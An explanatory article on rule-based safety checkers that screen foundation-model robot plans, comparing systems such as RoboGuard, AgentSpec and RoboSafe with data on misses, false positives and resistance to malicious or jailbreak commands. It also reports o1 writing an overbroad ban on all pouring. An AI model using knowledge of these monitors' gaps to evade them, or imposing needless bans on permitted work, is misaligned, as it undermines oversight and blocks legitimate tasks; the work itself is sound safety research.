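# Rule-based checking of foundation-model outputs in robotics: coverage, false positives and the cost of regeneration

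## How a rule-based checker stands between a foundation model and a robot

A rule-based checker is a program that tests a foundation model's output against explicit rules and accepts or rejects it before a robot acts on it. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data. In robotics, it may be a language model, a vision-language model (which also takes images) or a vision-language-action model (which turns images and words into movements). These models let people direct a robot with ordinary sentences instead of a program. They also make new kinds of errors, such as hallucinations, in which the output refers to objects, states or abilities that the scene or the robot does not have.

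Engineers have long kept robots safe by limiting their force and speed, setting minimum distances from people and planning paths that avoid collisions. These methods deal with positions and forces, so a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 do this. They tested six current foundation models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and found harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Their remedy is a guardrail, which is any external module that can block or change a robot agent's output. Some guardrails, including theirs, use a learned model to judge the output, while those called checkers use rules.

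### From a sentence to a movement

*RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a guardrail for household robots, uses the command "turn on the microwave" to show how one action can be harmless or dangerous depending on the scene. The robot may turn the microwave on if there is food inside but must not if there is a metal fork inside, and the wording of the command is the same in both cases.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from command to motion into planning, translation, execution and feedback. In a kitchen task, for example, the model plans by taking the command and data about the kitchen and breaking the goal into steps: find the microwave, close its door, turn it on. Translation software converts each step into calls to the robot's functions or into motor commands, which the arm and gripper carry out. The robot's sensors then record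 the result and send it back to the model, which may revise the remaining steps.

*RoboSafe* describes the same loop in symbols. At step t, the model π receives an observation o_t and the instruction T and produces an action a_t. The environment then returns the next observation, o_(t+1). Because π is a probability distribution over actions, from which the system draws a sample, the same kitchen and the same command can produce a sound plan one time and a dangerous one the next. This is one reason it can make sense to request another output after a rejection.

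Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* that end-to-end vision-language-action models map pixels directly to motor commands. Robots that use these models produce no written plan, so a checker can inspect only the command and the movements.

### Checking the command, the plan or the action

A check on this path can test the command, the plan or each low-level action. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts guardrails into the same three stages, under the names perception, planning and control. Later checks have more to test and leave less time to act on the result.

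A check on the command runs before any planning. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, SafeGate. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do, and lists the hazards. Fixed rules then convert that list into a verdict. Such a gate can reject "throw a knife at a person", but it cannot check the steps that the model will choose later. "Heat my lunch" is a harmless command, even if the resulting plan puts the lunch into the microwave with a fork still in it. The gate can catch that hazard only if the scene description mentions the fork.

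A plan checker can examine the whole sequence of actions before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which converts the plan into a formal sequence and runs it through an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each step of the sequence. The plan passes if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. A plan that puts a fork in the microwave and starts the microwave two steps later fails. But the check depends on a forecast of what the robot will encounter, which can turn out wrong if, for example, someone leaves a fork in the microwave after the plan has passed.

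A check on each action runs immediately before that action and uses the latest observation. *RoboSafe* places its guardrail at this point, as does *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a small language for writing such rules. *SAGE* (2026) checks each step without a language model, by comparing it with a symbolic record of the scene. Across four planning models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 steps whose preconditions did not hold, such as placing an object into a closed container. On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, the same check made plans more valid but no better at pursuing the right goal, since a valid plan can still start the dishwasher when the task is to turn on the microwave.

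An action check can catch the fork that somebody left a moment ago. But by then the robot has carried out all the earlier steps, which may include putting cutlery in the microwave and closing the door.

A designer can check at more than one point. Obi and colleagues follow their command check with conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot immediately. Zhu and colleagues use a task gate, an action gate and a commit gate. The commit gate reviews operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen within a long skill. Each gate compares a computed safety score with a threshold, so the gates are not rule-based, but the same arrangement would work equally well with rules.

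### The microwave rule in words, as a predicate and in temporal logic

In words the rule is short: never run a microwave with metal inside.

To test it, a program needs predicates, statements about the scene that are either true or false. *SafePlan* (2025), which screens commands and then checks plans, has typical ones: At(R, l) for "robot R is at location l", Located(o, l) for "object o is at location l", Holding(R, o) for "robot R is holding object o". They describe what an action needs and what it changes. Before the robot picks up a fork, it must be at the fork's location and must not already be holding it; afterwards, Holding(robot, fork) is true. The microwave rule defines an unsafe state in the same manner:

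Unsafe(m) = Microwave(m) ∧ On(m) ∧ ∃x [ In(x, m) ∧ Metal(x) ]

That is, m is a microwave, m is on, and some object x in m is metal. All of these conditions must hold at the same time, so a fork in a microwave that is off does not meet them.

The predicate describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends it to a sequence of moments by means of operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). If MetalInside(m) abbreviates the part about x, the rule for a given microwave m becomes:

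G ¬[ On(m) ∧ MetalInside(m) ]

One example rule is that the microwave must never be on while there is metal inside. Ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express "there is some object", so a checker has to write the condition MetalInside in terms of the objects it knows about: the fork is inside, or the pot is inside, or the knife is inside. If a metal object is missing from this list, the checker will not catch it in a running microwave.

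Wu and colleagues work through a seven-step plan that breaks a rule of this form, with a metal pot instead of the fork. Their checker applies each action's effect to a copy of the scene description and tests the copy after every step.

| Step of the plan | Metal inside? | Microwave on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: find microwave, pick up pot, find microwave, open it | no | no | passes |
| 5: put pot in | yes | no | passes |
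| 6: close door | yes | no | passes |
| 7: turn on | yes | yes | violates the rule |

Six of the seven steps are acceptable, and the other, "turn on", would be too if the pot were on the counter. A filter that searched the steps for dangerous words would find none.

The rule can also be written in terms of the order of actions. *RoboSafe* calls this a prerequisite predicate, which here requires the robot to take the fork out of the microwave before turning the microwave on. In LTL this could be written as ¬turn_on U take_out_fork, or "no turning on until the fork has come out". This version is easy to test against a log of past actions, but it is not equivalent to the rule about states. It makes sense only when there is a fork in the microwave to begin with, since otherwise the robot would wait forever for it to be taken out. It is also satisfied once the fork has come out, even if the robot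 later puts it back.

### What the world model must contain

A checker evaluates its rules against a world model, the robot's stored description of places, objects and people, rather than against the kitchen itself. Applying the microwave rule requires four facts from this model: that an object is a microwave, that it is on or will be after the next action, that it contains a second object, and that the second object is metal.

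In the example from Wu and colleagues, these facts come from different sources. The initial scene description identifies the microwave and the pot, and simulating steps five and seven shows that the pot is inside and the microwave is on. The scene description doesn't give the pot's material, so the system infers it from a general statement in its knowledge base that all pots are metal. That statement is false of ceramic pots, so in a household that owns one, the checker will reject a good plan to microwave it.

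Wu and colleagues treat a fact missing from the record as unknown (the open-world assumption) rather than false (the closed-world assumption, which is usual in databases). If missing facts counted as false, a fork of unrecorded material would count as non-metallic and a plan to microwave it would pass. They also add a rule for a running microwave that contains an object of unknown material. When a check needs a missing fact, their system prompts the user for it and updates the world model with the answer.

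But that extra rule also needs an object to apply to. If the door is shut and no camera has had a view of the interior, the world model contains no fork, of known or unknown material, and neither rule fires. A designer worried about this has to write another rule, perhaps that the robot must look inside before it turns the microwave on.

The format of the world model also limits which facts it can represent. Ravichandran and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are objects and regions. Its edges connect regions the robot can travel between, and connect objects to the regions from which the robot can reach them. This suits their robot, which drives around an office building. But the graph has no edges between objects, so it would have to be extended to represent "the fork is in the microwave".

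### Stop, regenerate, correct or ask

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), a position paper, divides a guardrail into a monitoring layer, which detects violations, and an intervention layer, which responds to them. In AgentSpec, a language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For the microwave rule, the trigger would be "turn on", one of the robot actions that AgentSpec monitors, and the condition would be that the microwave has metal inside. The rule could use any of four responses, each of which has its own keyword.

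*Stop* ends the task. The fork does no damage and the food stays cold.

*Regenerate* means asking the model for a new output, with or without telling it why the last one was rejected. Wu and colleagues give the model the number of the failed step, the rule, the facts that triggered it, the objects involved and a possible correction. They also prompt it to abort the task if no safe plan exists, and the system stops retrying after a fixed number of attempts.

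A checker can *correct* an output by changing it, without waiting for the model to generate a new one. *RoboSafe* can insert the missing steps, in this example taking out the fork, and then return to the original plan. A checker that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one is called a shield.

*Ask* brings in a person. In AgentSpec, the user inspects the situation and either allows the action or stops it. In SafeGate, the person supplies missing information, such as what the object in the microwave is made of. This is a deferral, a third verdict alongside accept and reject. Obi and colleagues distinguish deferrals that an answer can resolve from those where the system has detected a hazard that has no entry in its library. In the second case, somebody has to write the entry.

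The effect of a mistaken rejection depends on how the system responds. If the checker mistakes a plastic fork in the microwave for a metal one, stopping leaves the user's lunch unheated, regeneration takes time and computing, correction makes the robot move unnecessarily, and a question takes a moment of someone's attention.

### Misses, false positives and coverage

An output is either correct and safe or it is not, and a checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented example of 1,000 plans, 100 of which are wrong or unsafe.

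| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is correct and safe** | 855 (correct acceptance) | 45 (false positive) |
| **Plan is wrong or unsafe** | 28 (miss) | 72 (correct rejection) |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct and safe outputs that the checker rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that it accepts, here 28 of 100, or 28%.

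*Coverage* is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that the rules can detect, and the table alone does not reveal it. One has to know why the 28 plans got through. Suppose that 20 of them involved dangers for which there was no rule, such as a sealed container in the microwave when the only rule concerned metal. In the other 8 a rule did apply, but the world model lacked the fork. The rules could then have detected 80 of the 100 bad plans, the 72 that the checker rejected and these 8, so coverage is 80% while the checker catches only 72%. More rules would help with the 20 and do nothing for the 8, which need better perception. (This assumes that the checker rejected the 72 for the right reasons and not by luck.)

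Published figures need careful reading because the terms vary. The "bypass rate" in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is a miss rate over unsafe episodes. Wu and colleagues use "false positive" for an unsafe task that the system fails to reject and "false negative" for a safe task that it rejects, which reverses the usage here. Deferrals fit neither column of the table. A study that counts them as rejections will report fewer misses and more false positives than one that leaves them out.

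The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per plan. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, a safe plan of seven actions has about a 6.8% chance of at least one rejection.

A rule-based checker misses errors that nobody foresaw, and it also rejects some outputs that are correct and safe. After each rejection, the model may have to generate another output, which takes time and computation and may be no better than the last.

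## The case for fixed rules written by people

A foundation model's plans vary from one run to the next, and engineers who favour fixed rules want a check that doesn't. A program that looks up whether there is metal in the microwave returns the same result whenever the record of the scene is the same. If the robot stops, someone can trace the rejection to one rule and the facts that met its conditions. If the rule is wrong, they can edit it the same day. Correcting a model by training takes new data and a good deal of computing, which *RoboSafe* gives as an argument for runtime guardrails generally.

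The test also takes little computation, since it amounts to a handful of comparisons. Because the rules are written down, a safety assessor can check them against existing machine standards before anyone switches the robot on. A second language model used to evaluate the plan offers far fewer of these advantages, because its assessment may change with the plan's wording and nobody can read its criteria in advance.

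### A rule in five lines

AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, needs very little notation. This is one of their rules for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is an event, in this case that the robot is about to pour. The check line holds one or more predicates, and the exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate is true when the event occurs, AgentSpec carries out the response on the enforce line. Otherwise the action goes ahead. An ordinary Python function evaluates each predicate as true or false from the user's instruction and the task history. AgentSpec can run its rules before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent declares the task finished.

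Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The plan has five steps (find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour), and the first four don't trigger the rule. At the fifth, the function checks whether the laptop is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the robot stops with the mug still in its gripper.

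When a rule lists the objects a robot may pour water onto, any object the rule's writer forgot counts as unsafe. If the kitchen sink isn't on the list, the robot won't pour into it, which is a false positive. If the rule instead lists forbidden targets, it allows pouring onto any unsafe object the writer forgot, which is a miss. The writer therefore chooses how the rule fails by choosing which kind of list to use.

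Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules to cover 250 risky cases from SafeAgentBench, a set of hazardous household instructions and harmless counterparts. The pouring rule covers 96 of the cases. Without rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the risky instructions about breaking and dropping things, 68.75% of those about property damage and 15% of those about electric shock. With the rules, it carried out no risky instructions in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. If the rules caused all of that drop, they stopped the agent from completing about 7% of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. Evaluating the predicates took 1.11 milliseconds on average, compared with 9.82 seconds for a complete run of the agent.

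The zeros apply to hazards the rule-writers already knew about, because they worked from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks. To guard against overfitting, they report developing the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and testing them on the rest. But both parts come from the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well AgentSpec works on tasks written by other people.

The team also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from ten short guidelines, and its mistakes are an argument for human authors. From a guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 produced a ban on all pouring, houseplants included. Its rule about misplacing a lighted candle didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Its rule about the stove let through a kettle full of wine. It is hard to tell how often such things happened. Wang and colleagues give the model-written rules a precision of 95.56%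 and a recall of 70.96%, but they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is what recall normally means. So the rules missed either about 4% of the risky cases or about 29%. (o1 is an old model by now, and a current one may do better.)

### Prohibitions that span a whole task

The pouring rule concerns a single action. Two years before AgentSpec, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used linear temporal logic (LTL) to enforce prohibitions on the order of events.

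A person begins by stating the prohibition in English, for instance that the robot must not pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. A language model replaces the objects with placeholders, which leaves "don't pick up A before putting B in C", and translates this bare pattern into LTL. The objects then go back in under names from the robot's fixed vocabulary:

¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

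"Fish" has become "salmon" and "fridge" has become "freezer". A person should check substitutions like these, and in this system an expert confirms or corrects every formula. The software then joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton like the one in RoboGuard.

The planner, GPT-4, proposes one action at a time. Before the robot carries it out, a monitor predicts which predicates would become true or false and advances the automaton accordingly. The monitor allows the action if the automaton could still reach an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. When the planner declares the task finished, the automaton must already be in an accepting state, so the system can enforce duties as well as prohibitions. For example, under the rule "close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the robot can't finish while the fridge is open.

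If the system strikes out an action but leaves the planner's prompt unchanged, the planner is likely to propose the same action again. So a language model receives the broken rule in English, the forbidden action, and the predicates before and after it. This model cannot change the verdict. It only writes a short explanation, which the system adds to the planner's prompt.

In one example, the robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints, most of them too arbitrary for any planner to guess. It first tries to go to the bedside table, but the monitor rejects the move because the robot has to visit the bookshelf before that. The monitor then stops it from picking up the book because it hasn't turned on the coffee machine. The robot tries to finish twice too early, first when it still has to put the mail on the office table and visit the television, and again when it still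 has to visit a statue. After these four rejections, each with an explanation, it completes the task without breaking any constraints.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated household tasks, each with one to five constraints. In one set of experiments the constraints concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, while in the other they also concerned objects.

| GPT-4 agent | Rooms: completed task | Rooms: broke no rule | Objects: completed task | Objects: broke no rule |
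|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt, in experts' wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The two scores of 100% were almost guaranteed, because a run counted as unsafe if the automaton entered an invalid state, and the monitor is designed to prevent that using facts about every object taken directly from the simulator. The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because those agents differ only in whether an expert had checked the formulas. Checking added 16 and 6 percentage points to safety and 22 and 10 points to task completion. A mistranslated rule harms both, because it allows actions its author meant to forbid and blocks actions its author meant to allow.

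The team repeated the comparison on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, with two tasks, up to ten rules and two runs of each task. The agent with the chip broke no rules and had a 98% success rate. The agent with the rules in its prompt instead stayed safe in 34% of runs overall and in none with more than five rules. In three tests where the task itself contradicted the rules, the chip aborted the task, while the agents without the chip went ahead and broke the rules. These results assume correct translations and no mechanical failures. The tests also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well follow more rules in a prompt.

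### Reading the rules before the robot moves

Yang and colleagues connect the expert's check to ISO 61508 (more often cited as IEC 61508), a standard for the functional safety of programmable systems. They argue that constraints in a formal language could in principle meet such a standard because a person can verify them, and that even experts find it easier to verify an LTL formula than to write one. They say that meeting the standard was beyond the scope of their work, so their argument concerns only what an assessor is able to examine.

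A much simpler checker shows what such an examination can turn up. Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, let GPT-4o steer a mobile robot with two commands, one to go straight for some distance and one to turn. A command to go straight passes only if

l(θ) − |d| ≥ dist, for every direction θ from −r to r

where d is the commanded distance, l(θ) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in direction θ according to a laser scanner, and dist is the safety margin. If the robot wants to move 1 metre towards a wall 1.2 metres away and the margin is 0.3 metres, the move would leave only 0.2 metres, so the checker rejects it. Turns always pass.

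A reviewer can find possible problems in that rule by reading one line, whereas a neural network's weights contain no such line. The rule lets every turn through, which is reasonable for a round robot but less so for one with an arm sticking out. The robot can also go straight backwards, but the formula as printed takes θ from the direction the robot is facing, so a reverse move would pass or fail based on the free space in front of the robot. The code may well handle reversing properly.

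In a simulated room with mixed obstacles, the framework performed 267% better than the baseline under attack from malicious commands. But it also includes a defensive prompt and a memory of the previous step, so the improvement can't be credited to the distance rule alone. This kind of filter also needs a limit on retries, such as the one Wu and colleagues set, because the model may otherwise keep generating commands that would drive the robot into the wall.

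Rules become less legible as they get more complicated. One of the constraints in the book example allows the robot to visit the hallway at most three times. The constraint is eight words long in English, but in the LTL version the hallway appears thirteen times, in nested clauses. An expert can check that version, but most owners of a household robot could not.

### From a laboratory rulebook to a guard

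Many workplaces already have safety rules written by people, in manuals and operating procedures that no robot can execute. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn the rules of chemistry laboratories into runtime checks. Each written rule becomes a record with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the chemical in household bleach, the record is:

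| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO |
| Actions to which it applies | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the receiving container holds nothing incompatible |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

A language model fills in the record before the robot starts work. The team paraphrased 203 rules from laboratory manuals, hazard statements and other sources to make 812 examples, then trained the model on some and tested it on the rest. A compiler checks that the record is complete and that its substances are in a registry, then selects a check from a library according to the type of constraint. If the library has no suitable check, the compiler rejects the record. No language model is used while the robot works. The guard runs the checks that apply to each proposed action, using a live record of what each container holds,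 how much and at what temperature, then passes, modifies or blocks the action.

People write the rules and a model translates them, as in the safety chip, but automatic validation replaces the expert who approves each formula. In a test with 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios, checks compiled from records that people had labelled caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios, while checks compiled from the model's records caught 41. Translation errors account for the difference of 13. The other 16 got past every version because they needed kinds of check that the library lacked, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat, so even perfect translation would have left coverage at 77%. The human-labelled version also raised 4 false alarms.

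In Yang and colleagues' headline result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with checks from the translation model before its special training to 23.8% with checks from the final system. Both robots had guards, so the result does not compare a guarded robot with an unguarded one.

The team compared the modules, separately and together, with no guard at all on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak controller. Each configuration ran for 30 episodes (ten with each of three random seeds). The unguarded controller succeeded in 10% of episodes and committed 2.8 violations per episode. With every module active, success rose to 40% and violations fell to 0.6. The action filter alone produced most of the improvement, with 30% success and 0.9 violations. The planning, semantic and risk-scoring modules, each tested alone, left between 1.5 and 2.5 violations and never raised success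 above 20%.

Over 30 episodes, the full system and the action filter differed by three successes. The action filter is unrelated to the rulebook. It uses fixed numbers to keep the arm's joints away from their limits and cap their speed, so the largest gain came from the kind of limit that engineers were setting long before foundation models. The result supports fixed rules written by people, but it provides little support for translating laboratory manuals.

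On 14 ordinary tasks, the guard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of steps, and average success didn't fall on any of them. Most gains were smaller than the variation between seeds. All of these tests were in simulation, and the team makes no claim about safety in a real laboratory.

### Keeping the check apart from the model

Another argument is that a check should be independent of the model it checks. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that training can make a model's typical behaviour safer. But if training is the only safeguard, nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors when the model fails in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. They conclude that every plan and command should pass through an external layer that the model can't bypass. This layer shouldn't share parameters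 or training objectives with the model, and should share as little training data as possible, because otherwise the two may fail on the same input.

Suppose a hypothetical planner produces a bad plan in 5% of tasks. A checker with a 10% chance of missing any given bad plan lets one through in 0.5% of tasks. If the checker is closely related to the planner and misses half of its mistakes, it lets a bad plan through in 2.5% of tasks.

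Kim and colleagues admit that this independence is hard to secure when the guardrail is also a foundation model, since models from different companies share training data and design choices. This point favours fixed rules, which have no training data, though they think static rules can't cope alone with open-ended surroundings and include learned evaluators in their own design. A rule also loses some independence if it relies on the planner's perception for its facts. If the planner's vision-language model wrongly classifies the microwave as empty, the metal rule will accept a plan to turn it on. Kim and colleagues suggest using extra sensors to cross-check perception, which would suit a rule-based checker just as well.

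They also warn that the robot may end up unable to do anything if their decision gate, which can reject plans, and their action gate, which can adjust motor commands, each apply their strictest criterion. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. They propose instead that the robot widen its clearance around the child, from 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk to 1 metre for a hot object. It would also slow down, take another route and stop only if no safe route exists. This is a good objection to a crude ban, but the replacement, which sets a minimum distance, is also a rule that people can write down and review. A survey of the field, *From bits to atoms* (2026), likewise favours combining safety training in software with rigorous constraints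 in hardware.

### What somebody still has to write

*RoboSafe* argues that static rule filters handle implicit risks poorly in scenes that change and where earlier events matter. The safety chip can account for earlier events because its automaton tracks what has happened and what the robot still has to do. It doesn't address implicit risks, because a formula can mention only what is in its vocabulary, and someone has to think of a danger before writing a formula for it.

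Defenders of fixed rules accept this, but they can point out that the work is finite and that one good rule can cover many cases, as the pouring rule did with its 96. Still, somebody has to write the rules, keep the lists of objects up to date and, for temporal rules, know enough logic to check the formulas. Even a well-written rule applies only to what it names. AgentSpec treats "pour", "drop" and "throw" as different events, so if the robot drops the full mug on the laptop, the rule about pouring never runs.

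## The case for letting a model write or replace the rules

Some researchers think that a person could state a few general rules, or none, and a foundation model could work out what is dangerous in the room where the robot is. Similarly, a new office cleaner who is asked not to damage anything can see a laptop and work out that it must be kept dry, without being given a list of everything that water ruins.

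Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *HomeGuard* that dangerous combinations, such as a metal container in a microwave, multiply too fast for anyone to write a predicate for each. In a kitchen with 50 objects, a robot with 10 actions has 10 × 50 × 49 = 24,500 ways to combine an action, the object it acts on and one other object, without counting differences in the objects' states, such as hot, wet or cracked. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) add in *PROTEA* that rules require expert knowledge that is often unavailable, and that rules for one domain usually don't carry over to another.

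The number of those combinations overstates the problem, because most are harmless and one good rule can cover thousands of the rest. The case for letting a model write the rules is stronger for places that no rule-writer has seen. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called CORE. While the robot drives, a vision-language model uses its camera images to write conditions such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign), which marks the area around the sign as unsafe. The team set up six tasks that would lead a simulated robot into danger, for example past a line of traffic cones, and ran each five times. CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 93.3% of runs, compared with 16.6% when a language model wrote the rules before deployment, without seeing the place.

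The comparison covered only six tasks, and no engineer wrote rules for it. The team also gave the correct constraints for each place in advance to the system, which then prevented 96.6%. So rules written beforehand can work very well if the writer knows the building.

The main designs differ in how much they leave to a model:

| System | People supply | A model decides | What tests the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
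| RoboGuard | a few general rules | which formulas those rules imply here | an automaton |
| RoboSafe | eight example situations | the conditions for each action and sequence | Python code |
| SafeGate | hazard templates and a decision procedure | which hazards the command involves | a fixed gate, then a plan verifier |
| PROTEA | instructions to the judge | whether each step is harmful | the model itself |

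### RoboGuard: general rules, local formulas

Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not harm people, and stay away from hazardous areas. They also gave it a list of the robot's functions, such as `goto`, which drives to a region, and `inspect`, which examines an object. Neither the rules nor the list refers to a particular building.

The building comes in through the robot's map, the graph of regions and objects. RoboGuard passes the map to a language model that the team calls the root of trust. This model works separately from the planner and never receives the user's commands, so a user can't influence it through the wording of a request. It takes the rules one at a time, reasons through each in writing, and produces LTL formulas with a justification for each. The formulas consist of statements that pair a function with a place or object on the map.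 If the map includes a construction area, the rule about hazards might yield:

G ¬goto(construction_area_1)

A rule against blocking exits needs a different form, for which the model's instructions give a pattern:

G [ goto(exit_1) → F ¬goto(exit_1) ]

The formula means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else. RoboGuard combines all the formulas into one specification, φ_safe. It writes the plan in the same vocabulary of functions and places, and tests the plan with the automaton. If the plan fails, RoboGuard falls back on behaviour that satisfies φ_safe.

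RoboGuard's formulas change as the map grows. Suppose a user orders the robot to find a person and drive into them. If the map shows no people, RoboGuard writes no constraint about them and lets the robot explore. Once a person appears, it generates a formula that keeps the robot away from them. A fixed rule could have covered people just as well, but RoboGuard's model also has to decide whether a hammer on a workbench is a tool or a potential weapon, which can't be determined from a list of object types.

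Preparing the robot for another job means changing a sentence or two. For disaster response, the team dropped the privacy rule, because the robot has to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. For a construction site, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas, because the robot is supposed to work in them. Across both sets of rules, RoboGuard let through one unsafe behaviour and blocked no safe tasks.

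People still write the general rules in this design. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), models write those too, and an automated procedure amends them to agree better with a benchmark of safety questions. The amendments improved both human-written and generated rules. They also tended to make them more general, which leaves more for a model to interpret while the robot is working.

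### What RoboGuard's theorem guarantees

RoboGuard comes with a theorem that the plan leaving the second stage always satisfies φ_safe. This guarantee is useful because it holds however bad the planner is. The proof relies on every plan being finite and on a one-to-one match between the plan and a formula, which the shared vocabulary provides.

The guarantee doesn't show that φ_safe is the right specification. Let φ* be the specification a careful designer would have written for this building. The guarantee ensures safety by the designer's standard only if every plan that satisfies φ_safe also satisfies φ*. A plan that φ_safe permits but φ* forbids is a miss, and a plan that φ_safe forbids but φ* permits is a false positive. Nobody has written φ* down, so no proof can compare the two. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the generated specification matches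 the designer's understanding.

A plan can satisfy the exit formula as written and still leave the robot in the doorway. Suppose the robot drives to the exit and then calls `answer`, a function that only sends the user a message. The call counts as doing something other than going to the exit, so the plan satisfies the formula, unless the software treats such functions separately. Similarly, `inspect` drives the robot to the object's region, so a plan to inspect a drill could take it into the construction area without using the forbidden `goto`. The model has to write a second formula to prevent this. *GARV* (2026) addresses this kind of gap between an action's name and its effects. Its algorithm expands each high-level action into a trace of events on the graph, and a safety monitor checks the trace.

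The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. The difficult cases involved conditions about timing and objects with more than one use, such as the hammer. The balance between misses and false positives also depends on how the model interprets its instructions, which are to write as many constraints as safety requires without being too conservative.

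In tests with commands meant to cause harm, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3% and allowed all the safe tasks. Because the theorem alone can't explain that result, the model must also have written adequate formulas nearly every time. It did so less reliably when the team removed its step-by-step reasoning.

### RoboSafe: conditions that run as code

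*RoboSafe* also gives the guardrail its own model. In the main tests, this was Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o did the planning. The guardrail model writes conditions for the action the robot is about to take, and a Python interpreter runs them.

Forward predicates concern that next action. When the planner proposes turning on the microwave, the guardrail model lists the objects in the camera image with their states and materials. The system then searches a memory of earlier situations for the three most relevant. An entry combines a written explanation of the danger with executable conditions, such as a test of whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. The score of each entry m is:

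S(m) = ω [ 0.6 cos(action) + 0.4 cos(context) ]

Here cos(action) measures how similar the proposed action is to the stored one, and cos(context) does the same for the scene, the instruction and the recent steps. The weight ω favours entries with whichever label, "risky" or "benign", is rarer in the memory, since records of harmless actions would otherwise crowd out those of dangerous ones. With ω = 1, an entry that matches the action at 0.9 and the context at 0.5 scores 0.74, and one with those values reversed scores 0.66. A stored case about another microwave will therefore tend to score higher than one about another appliance in the same kitchen. Using the three entries as examples, the model explains the present risk and writes conditions to detect it. If any condition detects a danger, the guardrail blocks the action.

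Backward predicates concern the steps taken so far. The guardrail model derives them from the instruction when the task begins, and gives each a trigger, a response and a limit on the number of steps between the two. A predicate can express a prerequisite, such as the one that makes the robot take out the fork first. It can also express an obligation, where the response must come within the limit, or an adjacency, where the response must come immediately after the trigger.

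Suppose a robot is instructed to turn on the stove, then pick up a knife and slice an apple. Each step is fine on its own, but the plan leaves the stove on. The model might write a rule requiring the robot to turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on. Code checks the log of actions against this rule, and if the limit passes with the stove still on, the guardrail inserts a step to turn it off.

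The interpreter applies these conditions exactly, and a person can read them afterwards. But the model chose the limit of two steps, which would be too short for a task like boiling an egg. The model also has to foresee the problem from the instruction, before the robot acts. That may be one reason RoboSafe handled immediate hazards far better in tests than hazards that build up over several steps.

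RoboSafe adds new explanations and conditions to its memory as it works, provided the code runs without errors. This lets it build on its eight initial examples without anyone writing more rules. But code that runs can still be wrong. If the model writes a condition that treats every bowl as metal, the system may retrieve it as an example the next time the robot heats soup, and someone would have to review the memory to notice the mistake.

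### SafeGate: a model finds the hazards, fixed rules decide

Obi and colleagues use a language model to look for hazards that engineers didn't think to check for, but leave people to decide how to prevent them.

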